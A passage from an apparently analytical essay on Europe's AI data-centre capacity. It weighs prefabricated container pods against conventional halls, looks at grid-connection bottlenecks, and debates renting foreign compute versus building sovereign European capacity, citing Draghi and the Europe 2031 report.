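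The last row is the best case for Nvidia. It uses Draghi's US figure of 24 months for a conventional project and assumes that foundations, cooling and electrical equipment for containers take 12 months. The owner saves time on the hall as well as on the racks. The container project could take longer than 12 months if the site needs new transformers, which can take two years to arrive. The conventional project would then be late too.

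According to Europe 2031, some former industrial areas in countries such as Germany and Poland have grid connections of around a gigawatt. A gigawatt would supply about 360 pods, equivalent to half of Europe's AI capacity at the end of 2026. If several such sites became available, factory-built containers could add substantial capacity within two or three years. The bottleneck would then be finding these sites and getting permission to use them, which is work for governments and grid operators.

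Pods do little about the other causes. They use the same racks as a conventional hall, so the electricity costs the same. Buying containers a few at a time may somewhat ease the problems of capital and demand, but a bank would still want a long contract before financing 36 of them. A standard design could also help smaller European cloud companies that lack the engineers to design their own halls, but American companies can buy the same pods.

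Flexible power demand, which Nebius helped test in London, is more relevant to the longest waits, which are for grid connections. Connecting flexible sites earlier could save years, compared with the months a pod saves, but grid operators would have to change their rules.

### How much capacity Europe needs

Some writers doubt that Europe should aim for a share of AI computing equal to its share of the world economy, roughly 25%. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* argues that sovereignty means leverage and choices, and that Europe can't afford to build a domestic alternative to every technology. ICLE, an American law and economics research center, wants Europe to keep its access to American systems while it speeds up permits, grids and investment.

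There is also a practical argument for renting computing from abroad instead of building data centers in Europe. Chip factories are already running close to their limit, so Europe 2031 expects that a new European data center would mostly use chips that would otherwise have gone to another region. Europe could keep renting and spend the money on applying AI in its factories and hospitals. If the chip shortage ended, renting would also become cheaper, and the countries that had built the most data centers would bear the losses.

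Draghi replies that a future American government could make access to leading AI models depend on whether Europe changed its digital rules or dropped a tax. A hospital or factory that relied on those models would have little time to find a substitute if it lost access. Europe 2031 adds that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a region that held a significant share of the world's computing.

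Draghi also describes problems that companies already face. Some can't send their data abroad and may give up on AI if they have nowhere suitable to process it in Europe. Others pay extra. Amazon, for example, charges 15% more for its "sovereign cloud" in Germany than for its standard service.

The reply is convincing for sensitive work, but it doesn't justify a target of 25%. Draghi himself would let American operators supply most of the capacity from sites in Europe and reserve European control for the most sensitive uses. How much European-controlled capacity that requires depends on how many hospitals, ministries and manufacturers need it, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate. It could be a few gigawatts, which Europe could plausibly power from the Nordic countries, France and its old industrial sites without waiting for a grid connection in Frankfurt.
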